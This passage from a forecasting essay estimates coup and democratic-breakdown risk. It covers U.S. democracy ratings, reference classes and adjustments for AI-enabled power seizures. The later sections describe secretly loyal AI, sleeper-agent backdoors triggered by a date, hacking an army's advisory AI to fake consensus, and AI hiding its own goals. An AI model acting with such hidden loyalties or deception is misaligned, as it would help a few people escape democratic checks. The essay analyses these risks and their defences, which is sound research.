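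That does not prove the lower rate was right, because the six-month windows overlap, so they amount to only two or three separate tests, and they contain one coup. At the long-run rate of 1.6 successful coups a year, there is about a 17% chance of a gap as long as that between the question's opening and the Madagascar coup. Some individuals did considerably better than the crowd. In the last period, the most accurate of 69 forecasters had a relative Brier score of −0.40, where a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the rest of the crowd.

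The crowd also had an easier question than the models, since it had to say whether a coup would happen somewhere on a continent, while a model has to say which country. Manifold's *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*, a play-money prediction market, asked for the country. In August 2025 its favourites were Syria at 34% and Haiti and Niger at 14% each. Its top twenty did not include Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau or Benin, which all had coups or attempts before the end of the year. The probabilities for its top twenty add up to about 1.7 expected coups in the remaining months, more than the worldwide average of 1.3 successful coups in a full year since 2011. A small market like this is weak evidence about how well people can forecast, but it made the same kind of error as the models and ranked countries even less well.

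In mid-November 2025, 97 forecasters on Metaculus, possibly including bots, put the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before the new year at 30% (*Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America*, 2025). The African base rate alone would have given about 18% for those six weeks. Guinea-Bissau's army took power nine days after the question opened, but Metaculus had already annulled the question, so the forecast has no score.

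### Almost no rich democracies to learn from

None of the 21 onsets of instability in Goldstone and colleagues' test took place in a rich, long-established democracy. In their main sample, full democracies had 2.7 times the odds of instability of full autocracies, but the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 10.2. For losses of democracy and similar changes, it ran from 0.4 to 29.5. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether full democracies are more or less prone to instability than full autocracies. The full democracies also include countries much poorer and younger than the United States.

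Like Treisman's model, the two coup models estimate the risk in rich democracies from patterns in other countries, and as a result their estimates differ widely. Ulfelder's model gave the United States a 0.15% risk for 2014, according to The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014). Beger and Ward's gave it 2% for 2017, partly because US infant mortality is high for a rich country. Infant mortality is a good marker of poverty and weak government in the countries where most coups happen, but rich democracies have had too few coups to test whether it indicates coup risk there.

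## Expert ratings and forecasts for the United States since 2016

Expert ratings and prediction questions address the United States directly, which the statistical models cannot do. Every major set of ratings has fallen since 2016, though by different amounts, and experts' forecasts of specific events have often been too pessimistic.

### Five sets of ratings

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed colleagues at American universities since 2017 and asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports an average rating of 60 from 568 of them. V-Dem asks its experts specific questions, such as whether the legislature would investigate wrongdoing by the executive, and combines the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. Freedom House's analysts and advisers score political rights and civil liberties for a total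 out of 100. Coders at the Center for Systemic Peace apply Polity's written rules about how a country chooses and restrains its leaders. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, combines its analysts' judgements with opinion polls.

| Series | Scale | 2016 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch | 0 to 100 | Between 60 and 70 (from 2017) | 60 (July 2026) |
| V-Dem | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.57 (2025) |
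| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 89 | 83 (2024) |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | 8 | 0 (2025) |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.98 | 7.85 (2024) |

The decline in U.S. democracy ratings was mostly gradual until 2025. Freedom House's score fell from 93 to 83 between 2006 and 2024, and V-Dem's fell from 0.81 to 0.75, according to the Century Foundation's *Century's new democracy meter shows America took an authoritarian turn in 2025*. Pew Research Center found notable declines in 2025 in all three evaluations it compared, including V-Dem's. According to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration*, the Economist Intelligence Unit ranked the United States 34th that year, while almost three quarters of countries held steady or improved.

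Polity's rating has changed most abruptly. It was 5 at the end of 2020, one point below the threshold for a democracy, after Trump refused to accept his defeat. The score returned to 8 in 2021 and fell to 0 when Trump took office again in 2025, a change that the Center for Systemic Peace calls a presidential coup. V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit all still rated the country a democracy.

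Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the group's rating of American democracy stayed between 60 and 70 during Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency. The rating then fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025 and recovered to 60 by July 2026, about the same as in October 2020 (61). Experts recently gave similar ratings to Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and rated Canada 88.

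V-Dem recorded a much steeper fall. Nord and colleagues report that the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in 2025, from 0.75 to 0.57, a level last seen in 1965. The United States went from 20th to 51st of 179 countries and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. V-Dem counts 36 larger one-year falls among 25,464 country-years since 1789. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

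The biggest change was in Congress's ability to check the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 on its own scale. The courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The electoral components stayed level, mainly because V-Dem re-rates most election items only in election years, so the 2025 scores repeat its judgement of the 2024 vote. In a statement from the V-Dem Institute (2026), Lindberg calls the 2026 midterm elections a "critical test".

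The two expert series also differ in how far they fell between Trump's first term and 2025. Bright Line Watch's 2025 ratings were 5% to 13% below its October 2020 score, while V-Dem's 2025 score was 22% below its 2020 score. Part of the gap may come from V-Dem's formula, which partly multiplies the electoral and liberal scores together, so declines in the two scores compound each other.

### Forecasts of specific events

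Bright Line Watch also asks its experts how likely particular events are. The group's *Our Work* describes how it compared 69 past forecasts of events that would clearly harm democracy, each from 254 experts on average, with what happened. The experts were too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch now adjusts their median forecasts to match how often such events have occurred. For example, if events that experts put at 40% had happened 20% of the time, a new forecast of 40% would become 20%.

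In December 2025 the group launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, with 39 questions for 2025–2026 and the same questions for 2027–2028. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it tracked for 2025–2026 had happened, four of them before the launch. The five questions that forecasters had rated most likely all resolved yes. Forecasters had given a 13% chance to a government contract for a company that had donated to a group linked to Trump, and a 7% chance to a senior officer's run for Congress. Those two questions also resolved yes. Both events had already happened, but most forecasters had missed them.

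AI forecasting systems identified both, but one system also gave a 98% chance that a state had repealed a certain kind of free-speech law, based on evidence that Bright Line Watch judged insufficient. It's too early to score the index as a whole. Questions can resolve as yes at any time but mostly resolve as no only at the end of 2026, so the forecasts will look too low until then.

Bright Line Watch separates the chance that someone attempts a harmful act from the chance that the attempt succeeds, as coup researchers do. The first column below covers the adjusted expert forecasts, Metaculus and three AI systems. The second gives the experts' unadjusted estimates, which are probably too high.

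| Event | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success, if attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department investigates or prosecutes a leading Democrat, 2027–2028 | 46–61% | 79% (charges filed) |
| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2027–2028 | 11–45% | 43% (order not carried out) |
| At least two losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede, 2026 | 14–42% | 27% (winner not sworn in on time) |
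| President suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, 2027–2028 | 4–11% | 60% (in effect for a day or more) |

The forecasts depend heavily on how success is defined. Experts expect charges in 79% of cases against a leading Democrat but a conviction by 2030 in 7%.

They also gave probabilities for the American system in 2032: 24% for free elections with strong checks on power, 41% for free elections with moderate checks, 27% for unfair elections with weak checks, and 8% for a system in which voters can't remove those in power. The 8% alone is equivalent to about 1.4% a year, twenty times Treisman's estimate of the annual risk of breakdown on V-Dem's ratings (0.07%).

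Treisman's estimate is low partly because his model includes nothing about what a president does. Its main inputs, such as income and the age of the democracy, have barely changed since 2018, so it would give much the same estimate now. Polity's score of 5 for the United States in 2020 also meets his definition of a breakdown on that scale, only two years after the model put the yearly risk at 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. An overconfident model or stricter coding by Polity is a much more plausible explanation than such bad luck.

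### The midterm elections of 2026

All of these ratings predate the elections of 3 November 2026, in which the Democrats won back both chambers of Congress. Shortly before the vote, Rakich (2026), in *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*, found that the experts thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result. Brendan Nyhan, co-director of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that political scientists in the group's pre-election survey widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results.

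Neither the disruption nor the widespread denial happened. *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that losing Republican candidates quickly accepted defeat, as did Trump, though he later backtracked. The adjusted experts (14%) and Metaculus (17%) therefore look better than the AI systems (median 37%) on the question about refusals to concede. Such refusals were also rare in the 2022 midterms, when Kari Lake in Arizona was the only prominent election denier who refused to accept the result.

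The political scientist Frances Lee predicted in September that the elections would follow the normal pattern of midterms, a position she called "falsifiable optimism". In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she concludes that she was too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and redrawing districts did not save the Republican majority.

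A month earlier, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way had written that the United States had "crossed the line into competitive authoritarianism". *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul, 2026) quotes this passage, then argues that Trump's autocratic project is now winding down. The Republican defeat is compatible with Levitsky and Way's claim, because competitive authoritarian governments hold real but unfair elections and sometimes lose them, as Orbán did. But it counts against any claim that the playing field was steeply tilted. Levitsky told Langfitt that the administration had tried about two dozen ways to gain an advantage and that none had worked, often because courts blocked them.

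A landslide is also an easier test than a close election. Nyhan thinks the result was hard to deny because it was so clear, and Robert Shapiro, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes the same point in WAMC's *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (2026). Shapiro sees a more lasting protection in the Constitution, which leaves the states to run elections. Nyhan also thinks voters were mostly rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran. A president with a strong economy might lose less support for the same attacks on institutions.

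### Whether the ratings are too harsh

Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* (2026), from a conservative opinion site, accuses Bright Line Watch's experts of political bias. Democrats do far outnumber Republicans among American political scientists, and some of the survey's results are consistent with the charge. The experts' rating of American democracy fell by about four points when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The capture raised questions about the American president's war powers but changed little about elections or courts in the United States. The experts' forecasts have also tended to be too pessimistic, which suggests that their ratings may be too low.

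Raters' standards can also shift. Democrats in the public survey rated American democracy at 56 in 2017, but they now give 63 for that same year. If experts' standards have shifted similarly, a rating of 60 in 2026 may not describe the same conditions as a 60 in 2020.

The speed of the decline is another reason for doubt. Nord and colleagues calculate that American democracy declined as much in about a year as Hungary's did in over four years under Orbán and Turkey's did in about a decade under Erdoğan. Orbán rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, whereas Trump did much of what he did in 2025 by executive order, which courts can block and the next president can revoke. Two countries with the same score can therefore be in very different positions, depending on whether their leaders have changed the rules or mostly ignored them.

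The best reply to the claim that these ratings reflect experts' mood is that they rest on acts nobody disputes. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. He pardoned about 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol and fired the internal watchdogs of at least 17 agencies. He also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, and four federal judges ruled those orders unlawful. The Justice Department sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records. Raters of any party would still have to decide how much weight to give these acts.

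The experts' political leanings also don't explain their ratings. In the July 2026 public survey, Republicans rated American democracy at 59 and Democrats rated it at 50. The experts rated it at 60, but their average should have been closer to 50 if they were simply voicing Democratic opinion. Their rating rose by seven points while Trump was in office, and 81% of them said American elections are largely free of fraud and manipulation, compared with 62% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans.

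Bias could plausibly account for a few points, judging roughly by the Maduro episode, but not for most of a fall as large as V-Dem's. The decline in checks on the president is well documented, but its size is much less certain, as is the claim that it is the fastest in modern history. Little and Meng criticize expert ratings because objective measures, such as lost elections, show less decline. Their criticism is stronger now that the ruling party has lost the midterms.

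### One country, two reference classes

The estimated chance that American democracy will break down within ten years, by V-Dem's rules, depends on the reference class. Democracies at least fifty years old have gone 1,076 country-years without a breakdown, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.5% over ten years and an upper bound of 2.8%. About half of the democracies in an episode of autocratization on V-Dem's 2025 list had already broken down. The United States belongs to both classes, and the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

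The old democracies' record can't be used alone because nearly all of it comes from years in which democracy was not declining, so it provides little evidence about an old democracy that has just lost a quarter of its score. The episodes can't be used alone either, because most took place in younger or poorer countries, and the United States also has the strong courts and long democratic history that Boese-Schlosser and colleagues linked to resilience.

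Narrowing the class to old, rich democracies in an autocratization episode leaves very few cases. V-Dem's 2025 list includes at least three: Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. None has broken down, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 12.5% and an upper bound of 63%. With three cases, the estimate depends mostly on the formula, and V-Dem added Italy and the United Kingdom only in 2025. Outcomes in poorer countries with long democratic histories are mixed. Botswana recovered without a breakdown, while Mauritius became an autocracy in 2023 and a democracy again in 2025.

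A forecaster can instead start from the breakdown rate of old democracies and update on the American episode. This approach assumes that V-Dem would record an episode before almost any breakdown. About 3 of the 25 countries behind the 1,076 years, or 12%, are in an episode now. If old democracies decline without breaking down at that same rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.12, or about 8. This raises a prior of 0.5% to 4% and a prior of 2.8% to 19%. The American decline was also much steeper than most, which would justify a higher ratio.

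The other method is to average the two classes, weighted by the probability that the American episode will turn out like a typical one.

| Weight on the episode class | Ten-year risk, if old democracies run 0.5% | Ten-year risk, if old democracies run 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 25% | 13% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 26% |

The choice between 0.5% and 2.8% hardly matters once the weight reaches 25%, because the risk is then roughly half the weight with either figure. Whether experts have exaggerated the decline therefore matters far more to a forecaster than greater precision about Treisman's model. Someone who thinks the ratings mostly reflect bias should choose a weight near 5%, and someone who accepts V-Dem's account might choose 25% or more. The results from Bayes' rule, 4% and 19%, correspond to weights of about 7% and 35%.

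The midterms should lower any of these estimates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the opposition wins a free national election in 30% of declining democracies that are heading for breakdown and in 75% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, which lowers an estimate of 4% to under 2% and an estimate of 19% to about 9%. A much smaller ratio would be hard to defend, because Venezuela's democracy broke down even though the opposition won the legislature in 2015.

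## How forecasters adjust historical rates for AI

The forecasts for the United States are all based on historical data from a time when plotters and presidents needed other people to carry out their plans. Forecasters who expect AI to do those people's work need to adjust the historical rate, but no past coup shows by how much.

### The argument that past rates are too low

The main argument for raising the rate comes from a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation, that AI could replace those people, and that one person or a few could control the AI's loyalty and access to it. If all three claims are right, past rates understate the risk.

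History mostly supports the claim that coups require cooperation. Arms manufacturers are a useful test, since they have plenty of weapons and no army. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Davidson whether any had ever staged a coup, and Davidson knew of none. He thinks a manufacturer would need trained soldiers to use the weapons and rival manufacturers to join it. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one company's AI designed all of an army's weapons, the company would not need its rivals either.

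Whether AI could replace so many people is much less certain. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson says the risk changes sharply once replacement is complete, because a president whose soldiers use AI still needs them until robots can take their place. Forethought calculates that AI companies could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if the systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced.

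*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. But most of a soldier's work is physical, and the paper predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments and in human institutions that keep to their own schedules. Armies test new weapons slowly and buy them through such institutions, so they could lag years behind AI companies.

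So far, AI seems to have taken over more of the work in AI companies than in armies or governments. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, report that Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. No army has machines that can replace its soldiers, although Davidson points out that AI-guided drones already matter in some wars. Governments also still depend on their staff. Davidson gives the example of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, whose attempts to fire officials met resistance partly because the state had to keep working. For the next few years, forecasters should therefore base most of any adjustment on what AI companies and presidents could do without robot soldiers.

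Forethought calls an AI system singularly loyal if it openly obeys one leader. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. Forethought expects legislators and officers to foresee this danger and press for machines that follow the law. But it argues that a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, that the law is often unclear, and that people examine new weapons less carefully when they fear a war. To succeed, the leader would have to overcome the opposition from legislators and officers. This would be much easier for a president whose party controlled the legislature, as it is with self-coups.

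A secret loyalty is one that an AI hides from its users. Researchers have already built simple versions, called sleeper agents. One wrote reliable code until the year was given as 2026, then began to add security flaws. In 2025, Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. It worries that if AI did all of a company's research, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including the systems that design weapons, without anyone else knowing.

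Anyone who secretly made an AI loyal to them would risk getting caught. Davidson says a stored copy of the model might fail a test invented five years later, and records of its training might survive. He also expects a modern army to run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he is unsure whether one company's AI could secretly keep control of them all. Filan added that anyone who has built an AI that can hide its loyalty has to wonder whether it is also hiding goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of the AI taking over the country might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests that the AI had never learned to pass, and that executives may already be willing to deploy AI widely despite such risks. These obstacles make open loyalty more likely than secret loyalty, since a president who publicly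 demands obedient robots doesn't need to conceal their loyalty.

Forethought expects a few people to gain exclusive access to the most capable AI because training costs are rising, because governments may merge companies into one national project, and because the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had led the rankings on a widely used test of difficult science questions. Stix and colleagues say companies use their best systems internally first and might never release some of them. They argue that a company could gain power this way without outsiders noticing, though they admit that outsiders know very little about internal use. Competition makes exclusive access less likely, since rivals have usually caught up within months. Staff who change employers also spread ideas and would talk about a plot. But a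 lead of a few months could become decisive if AI made research much faster.

Davidson doubts that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough for a coup unless the army already had obedient machines. The most obvious use of that access would be to get such machines into the army, for example by asking the AI which political strategy would persuade the army to buy them. He thinks a president with openly loyal robots would hardly need brilliant advice. Forecasters should therefore treat control of the deployed machines as the main danger and exclusive access mostly as a way to gain that control.

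### Multiplying attempts, success and holding

The simplest adjustment keeps the historical rates and multiplies the chance of a coup attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an old, rich democracy has a 0.3% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed. The yearly risk of a successful coup is then 0.15%, which is between the best guess and the upper bound for democracies at least fifty years old. Over ten years the risk is 1 − 0.9985^10, or about 1.5%.

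If AI triples the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 80%, the yearly risk becomes 0.9% × 0.8, or 0.72%, and the ten-year risk is 7.0%. If there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives, the ten-year risk is the average of 7.0% and the 1.5% risk without it, or 4.2%.

That average assumes AI is either available for all ten years or never arrives. If the 50% chance of arrival is spread evenly over the decade, plotters have the AI for only part of it, and the risk is 3.0%.

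The multipliers are invented, and they affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. The table gives the ten-year risk if the AI is available for all ten years.

| Attempts, compared with the past | 20% succeed | 50% succeed | 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| The same | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Three times as many | 1.8% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| Ten times as many | 5.8% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

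All twelve figures start from the same historical rate of 0.3%, but the highest is about seventy times the lowest because the multipliers differ. Spending far more time on refining the historical rate than on choosing the multipliers is therefore a poor use of a forecaster's time.

Forethought's arguments about familiar kinds of coups suggest that AI could raise both the rate of attempts and the rate of success. Attempts might rise because AI could cause mass unemployment and new political conflicts, and coups have been more common during such upheaval in the past. AI could also help plotters succeed by spreading the belief, central to Singh's theory, that everyone else has already joined. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for advice, and plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support.

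These effects overlap, though. If plotters act when they expect to win, as Zhu argues, better odds will tempt people who would not have tried before. These extra attempts would be riskier, so the success rate might stay near 50% while attempts rose. A forecaster who triples attempts because AI helps plotters win, then raises the success rate for the same reason, has probably counted the same advantage twice. Tripling only the attempts gives a ten-year risk of 4.4% instead of 7.0%.

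AI could have its largest effect on how long a successful plotter stays in power. Suppose one in five successful plotters now keeps power for ten years, and AI raises this to one in two by replacing officials who might stop cooperating. The chance that a coup in the next ten years installs a leader who keeps power for ten years then rises from 0.3% to 3.5%, nearly twelvefold. If AI did not help plotters keep power, the increase would be less than fivefold.

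This matters even more in autocracies. Davidson thinks a leader is more likely to use AI to take complete control in China or Russia than in the United States, because Chinese and Russian leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. Such a takeover would not appear in any list of coups and would show up only as a regime that lasted longer than expected.

### Adding a risk that starts with deployment

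Multiplying a country's historical coup rate by a factor for AI works badly for a coup by an automated army. This method assumes that AI makes an existing danger larger, so it gives a country with almost no historical risk a low estimate even when the multiplier is large. But Norway's history of stable government would offer little protection against an automated army that obeyed one general.

The alternative is to leave the historical risk alone and add a separate yearly risk that begins when the AI is in use. If the historical risk is h, the added risk is a, and the AI arrives after t years, the risk over T years is

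1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − a)^(T − t).

If h is 0.15% and a is set at 1% for illustration, the ten-year risk is 1.5% if the AI never arrives, as before. The risk is 3.5% if it arrives after eight years, 6.3% after five years, and 9.1% after two years. The date of arrival matters about as much as the size of the added risk, so forecasters who use this method also need a forecast of AI progress.

When the risk starts depends on the route to power. The risk that an army turns robots against the government starts when the army deploys them. The risk from exclusive access starts earlier, when a company begins using a powerful system internally. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders may not know when that is. A forecaster who counts from when the public first sees a system will start too late.

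The added risk might also end. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Davidson predicts a dangerous period followed by a safer one, in which AI systems throughout the government, army and economy refuse to help anyone remove checks on power. He thinks democracies could then be much more secure than they are today. Suppose the AI arrives five years into a thirty-year forecast. If the added 1% lasts for the rest of the period, the total risk is 26%. If it disappears after ten years, the total is 14%, or 12% if the historical risk disappears too.

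Forecasters have to estimate the risk that AI adds from a judgement about how an AI-enabled coup would happen, because they cannot estimate it by counting past cases.

### Building the estimate from steps

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson gave a rough estimate of 10%, which he called "very made up". He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI and their chief executives using it to gain a little more influence. He was less sure that someone would do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would then work. He gave each of these two steps 40%.

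Davidson's estimate of 10% is lower than the 16% that two steps of 40% give. The conditions he called likely could account for the difference. If two of them had an 80% chance each, the combined probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 10%. While explaining his answer, Davidson began to think it might be too low, because either a company or a president could stage the coup and the two risks add up. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%.

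Small changes in the probability assigned to each step change the result a lot. Two steps at 30% give 9% and two at 60% give 36%, and it would be hard to show that either pair is less reasonable than two at 40%. Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps. An executive who tries something egregious has probably already judged that it will work, so the chance of success given an attempt should be higher than the chance for an executive picked at random.

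Davidson didn't specify a period for the 10% estimate he gave Filan. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he gave the same figure for the next thirty years, compared with about 2% if political trends continued and AI played no part. He gave no number for the next five years, but said he wouldn't see a risk over that period if it weren't for the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In that scenario, AI research might be automated within three years, a few people might control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power might follow the year after that.

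Historical rates still provide a check on such estimates. A 2% risk over thirty years is 0.07% a year, the same as Treisman's estimate for the United States using V-Dem's ratings. A 10% risk is 0.35% a year, about five times as much. That is above the upper bound of 0.28% for democracies aged fifty or more, so the 10% estimate can't be justified by their record and depends on Davidson's view that the next thirty years will be different.

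Someone who accepts Davidson's reasoning about AI but thinks his 2% is too low could keep either the fivefold increase or the same absolute increase in risk. The other two starting points in the table are the ends of the Skeptonomics blog's range for old democracies.

| Thirty-year risk without AI | If AI multiplies the yearly risk by five | If AI adds the same extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
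| 6% | 28% | 14% |
| 26% | 79% | 32% |

Keeping the ratio makes sense if AI mainly helps leaders exploit institutions that are already weak. Keeping the extra risk makes more sense if the threat is an army of obedient robots, because the robots would be about as dangerous in a country with strong institutions as in one with weak institutions. Davidson worries about both, so the answer is probably somewhere between the two columns.

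Forecasters can also use historical rates to check single steps. Davidson gives the plan a 40% chance of working, a little below the 50% success rate of ordinary coups and less than half the success rate of self-coups by elected leaders, which is over 80%. A figure below the historical average seems reasonable for a company executive who controls no soldiers and must keep the AI's loyalty secret, but too low for a president who already commands the army. Historical rates provide no evidence about the earlier steps, such as whether one company will get far ahead of the rest.

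### Reasons to adjust downwards

AI could also make coups harder, most directly if AI systems refuse to take part, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system and, more tentatively, never to fire on a country's own citizens.

Anthropic gave its Claude models a similar role in the constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed "many hands" to help them, and that AI could remove this check by replacing the helpers. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as some of those hands and to refuse to help with such seizures, even when the request comes from Anthropic. But the constitution covers its general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A military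 system is more likely to be specialised. Anthropic also writes the rules and trains the models, so the protection is weakest against the company's own leaders.

An AI would also have to recognise a coup. Much of the work leading to one is legal and ordinary, such as lobbying or looking for security flaws, and a plotter can divide it into small tasks that look innocent. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records of how people use AI and have several people review them. A plotter inside an AI company might instead use a version without safeguards. Forethought suggests companies either stop making such versions or require several people to approve their use.

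Forethought considers three ways for an AI to decide what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and each could be abused. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, they gain enormous power. If it defers to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Filan worried instead that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which an army that always upheld existing law would have prevented.

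AI can help a government's defenders as well. Forethought recommends that companies use new hacking abilities to find and fix flaws in the systems of AI companies, armies and governments before releasing those abilities more widely. It also recommends that AI alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts could reduce attempts as well as successes, since plotters have to discuss their plans with someone and would risk exposure by consulting an AI that reports them.

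Competition between developers offers another protection. Davidson suggests that two companies could train their systems separately and check each other's for secret loyalties. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of hiding one. The chance that both do is 1% if the two are independent, but about 5% if half of the cases come from a cause that affects both systems, such as one company's AI helping to build the other's. Davidson also suggests letting one company's AI control a robot and the other's shut it down. That would stop a disloyal robot, but a plotter in the second company could use the same power to disable robots defending the government.

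The worked example can include these protections. Suppose AI that reliably refuses would halve the number of attempts and cut their success rate to 20%, which gives a ten-year risk of 0.3%. If there is a 50% chance that no powerful AI arrives, a 25% chance that it arrives and helps plotters, and a 25% chance that it arrives and refuses, the overall risk is 2.6%. It would be 4.2% if any powerful AI that arrived helped plotters. With these numbers, powerful AI lowers the risk only if the chance that it helps plotters, given that it arrives, is below about 18%.

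Forethought doesn't think a leader could easily remove all of these protections. A government can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Forethought also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The clearest example is an executive who gains sole control of a powerful AI system without planning to. Even protections that a determined plotter could defeat might therefore prevent most attempts.

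Davidson lists several developments that could help forecasters update their estimates, including the gap between the leading AI companies, whether companies share their best systems with outsiders, and how much of the government and army has been automated. He would also watch how well safeguards stop AI from breaking the law, and whether courts and legislators can see how companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities. An automated army would justify a sharp increase in the estimate of added risk if one official controlled every machine, but a much smaller increase if several commanders had to approve each large operation.

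## Whether political history can inform forecasts about AI at all

All of these adjustments start from a historical rate or use one as a check. Some critics think historical rates can't serve either purpose, because a seizure of power with advanced AI would be too unlike any recorded coup.

### One event, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of the reference class problem in 1949. A single event belongs to many classes, the classes can have different rates, and the counts don't determine which class is right. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That often doesn't identify a single class, because an event can belong to two narrow classes with almost no cases in common.

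Suppose, with invented numbers, that old democracies had 10 coups in 1,000 country-years, a rate of 1%, and countries with heavily automated armies had 10 coups in 100 country-years, a rate of 10%. Only 10 country-years belong to both classes. If all 10 coups in each class happened in those years, the rate for old democracies with heavily automated armies is 100%, and if none did, it is 0%. Either result is compatible with the overall rates of 1% and 10%. At present, there are no real cases of an old democracy with a heavily automated army.

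Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief, and not only the view that it is a frequency. A forecaster can call 0.3% a personal belief, but other people have no reason to share it unless the forecaster can explain which facts about the case matter, and that amounts to choosing a class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that switching to degrees of belief does not solve the problem for single cases.

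Statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer can check that its forecasts match the accident rates among young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers at the same time. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that no finite dataset can confirm a match in every possible group. These methods also do little for a forecaster predicting one kind of event in one country.

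### Coups happened mostly in poor, weak states

One objection to using the historical record is that most coups took place in poor countries with weak institutions, whereas the countries that lead in AI, mainly the United States and China, are neither poor nor institutionally weak. If so, the worldwide coup rate overstates the risk in the countries that matter most.

Both premises are largely true, but a forecaster can accept them and still learn from history by using a narrower reference class, such as democracies at least fifty years old, which gives a lower estimate.

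Powerful states have had coups too. Nuclear-armed states, one possible class of technologically advanced countries, have had at least three coup attempts in roughly 500 country-years: by French generals in 1961, Soviet hardliners in 1991 and the Pakistani army in 1999. Only the Pakistani attempt succeeded, so the rates are about 0.6% a year for attempts and 0.2% for successes. These rates exclude Russia's successful self-coup in 1993, when President Boris Yeltsin illegally dissolved parliament and then had tanks shell its building. Pakistan is arguably too poor to belong in the class, and without it the rate of successful coups would be zero.

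The objection is also weaker for takeovers by sitting leaders because, as Davidson says on AXRP, mature democracies have recently looked much less robust to these than to military coups. The record of old democracies doesn't apply to China, where the more relevant question is whether one leader could use AI to free himself from the party that can now remove him.

### AI removes what produced the rates

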